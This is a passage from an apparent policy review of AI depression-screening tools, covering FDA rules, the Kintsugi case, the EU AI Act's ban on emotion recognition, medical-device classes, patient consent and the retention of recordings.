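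The FDA treats taking measurements from an image as analysis, so even a plain smile count falls under the rule if its purpose is to help assess depression, however carefully the summary is worded. Software that receives only a transcript has a better chance of exemption if it meets the other three conditions. Developers therefore face stricter rules for the channels that have so far added least to accuracy.

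Kintsugi's experience shows how hard the regulated route is. The company sought *De Novo* classification, the FDA's pathway for new types of low- or moderate-risk device, for software that analysed 20 seconds of speech for signs of depression and anxiety. According to *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, its slides for the FDA's advisory committee, the company held four one-hour meetings with the agency from 2022 to 2025, on matters from the choice of reference standard to the design of the main trial.

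The slides give 75% as a lower bound for both sensitivity and specificity, and an "indeterminate" rate of 35%, the share of people who would get no result. The company called this a fifteenfold increase in usable screening, since clinicians screen for depression in under 4% of US primary care visits. That comparison doesn't account for how often the results are correct. In the general practice with 100 depressed patients in 1,000, 650 people would get a result if indeterminate results were equally common among patients with and without depression. With sensitivity and specificity at the lower bound, the test would identify 49 of the depressed patients and produce 146 false positives, so about a quarter of its positive results would be correct.

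Kintsugi closed after failing to secure FDA clearance (Hart, *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*). Its founder, who blamed timing and a distressed market after spending $30 million, released the company's models and research to the public (Chang, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*). Accounts differ on whether the company applied to the FDA. Its slides refer to a pivotal study "in its FDA De Novo submission", while Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) states that it spent $16 million on regulatory work and never filed. A developer who built a depression test on the released models would face the same FDA requirements.

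The FDA has not yet settled which tests a language model that writes clinical summaries would have to pass, for example if it drafts "flat affect" from a video. At the November 2025 meeting, FDA staff distinguished software that is not a device, low-risk functions for which the agency does not enforce its rules, and digital mental-health devices that need review before sale. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper asking how it should assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a tracker on an app maker's website, counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental-health condition among them.

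### Rules in the European Union

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. Guan and Yin point out that the Act distinguishes inferring an emotion from detecting an expression or recognising a physical state such as pain or fatigue. The distinction between detecting an expression and inferring an emotion is close to the one between an indicator, such as a smile count, and an interpretation, such as "reduced positive affect".

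A psychiatric interview in a hospital is a medical use, so the ban should not stop it. But the medical exception is narrow. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gave a system for detecting burnout or depression at work as an example of what remains prohibited, so an employer could not defend such a system as a health measure. The clinic is also the clinician's workplace. If software inferred emotions from both faces on a recorded call, the ban could apply to its analysis of the clinician, though not of the patient.

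The Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk outside the settings where it is banned. High-risk systems are subject to duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight, and anyone using emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. AI in a medical device is also high-risk if an independent body has to assess the device before sale. Under the Act as passed in 2024, most high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products such as medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so clinics and developers should check the current consolidated text.

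EU medical-device law applies alongside the AI Act. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, which requires an independent assessment before sale. The software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Guan and Yin decline to assign one class to all facial analysis because the class depends on the intended use. A tool that helps decide whether a suicidal patient can go home is hard to place in class IIa, because a wrong decision could lead to death.

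### Consent and stored recordings

Kintsugi's slides promoted its software as "invisible to the patient", running in the background of a telehealth call. This is a concern for patients, because agreeing to a recorded appointment does not mean agreeing to an analysis of their mental state. Guan and Yin want separate consent for recording, inferring mental health, developing models, sharing data and reusing it later. They also want clinics to keep care apart from research, so that patients can refuse to let a company train models on their interviews and still see the psychiatrist.

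Both EU and US law protect these recordings. EU data-protection law treats health data as a special category that organisations may process only on listed grounds, such as explicit consent or the provision of care. In the US, HIPAA's health-privacy rules count full-face images and voice prints among the identifiers that a hospital must remove before it can treat a record as de-identified under the standard checklist, and removing them leaves little of a video interview. Sharing only the measurements is safer, but Guan and Yin warn that facial features and embeddings can still allow someone to identify a person or infer their health. They would limit access to and storage of the embeddings and inferred labels as well as the video.

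Deleting recordings early protects patients' privacy but makes reports harder to check. A clinician can verify "took 2.2 seconds to answer at 06:12" only while the clip exists, and a clinic that changes its software needs the old recordings to rerun the analysis. If the clinic deletes everything after a week, "marked slowing" stays in the notes with no recording to check it against. One compromise is to keep the short clips that support statements in the record for as long as clinicians rely on those statements, and to delete the rest on a fixed date the patient knows in advance. The clinic could then no longer rerun whole interviews, so it would have to start a new baseline after each software update.
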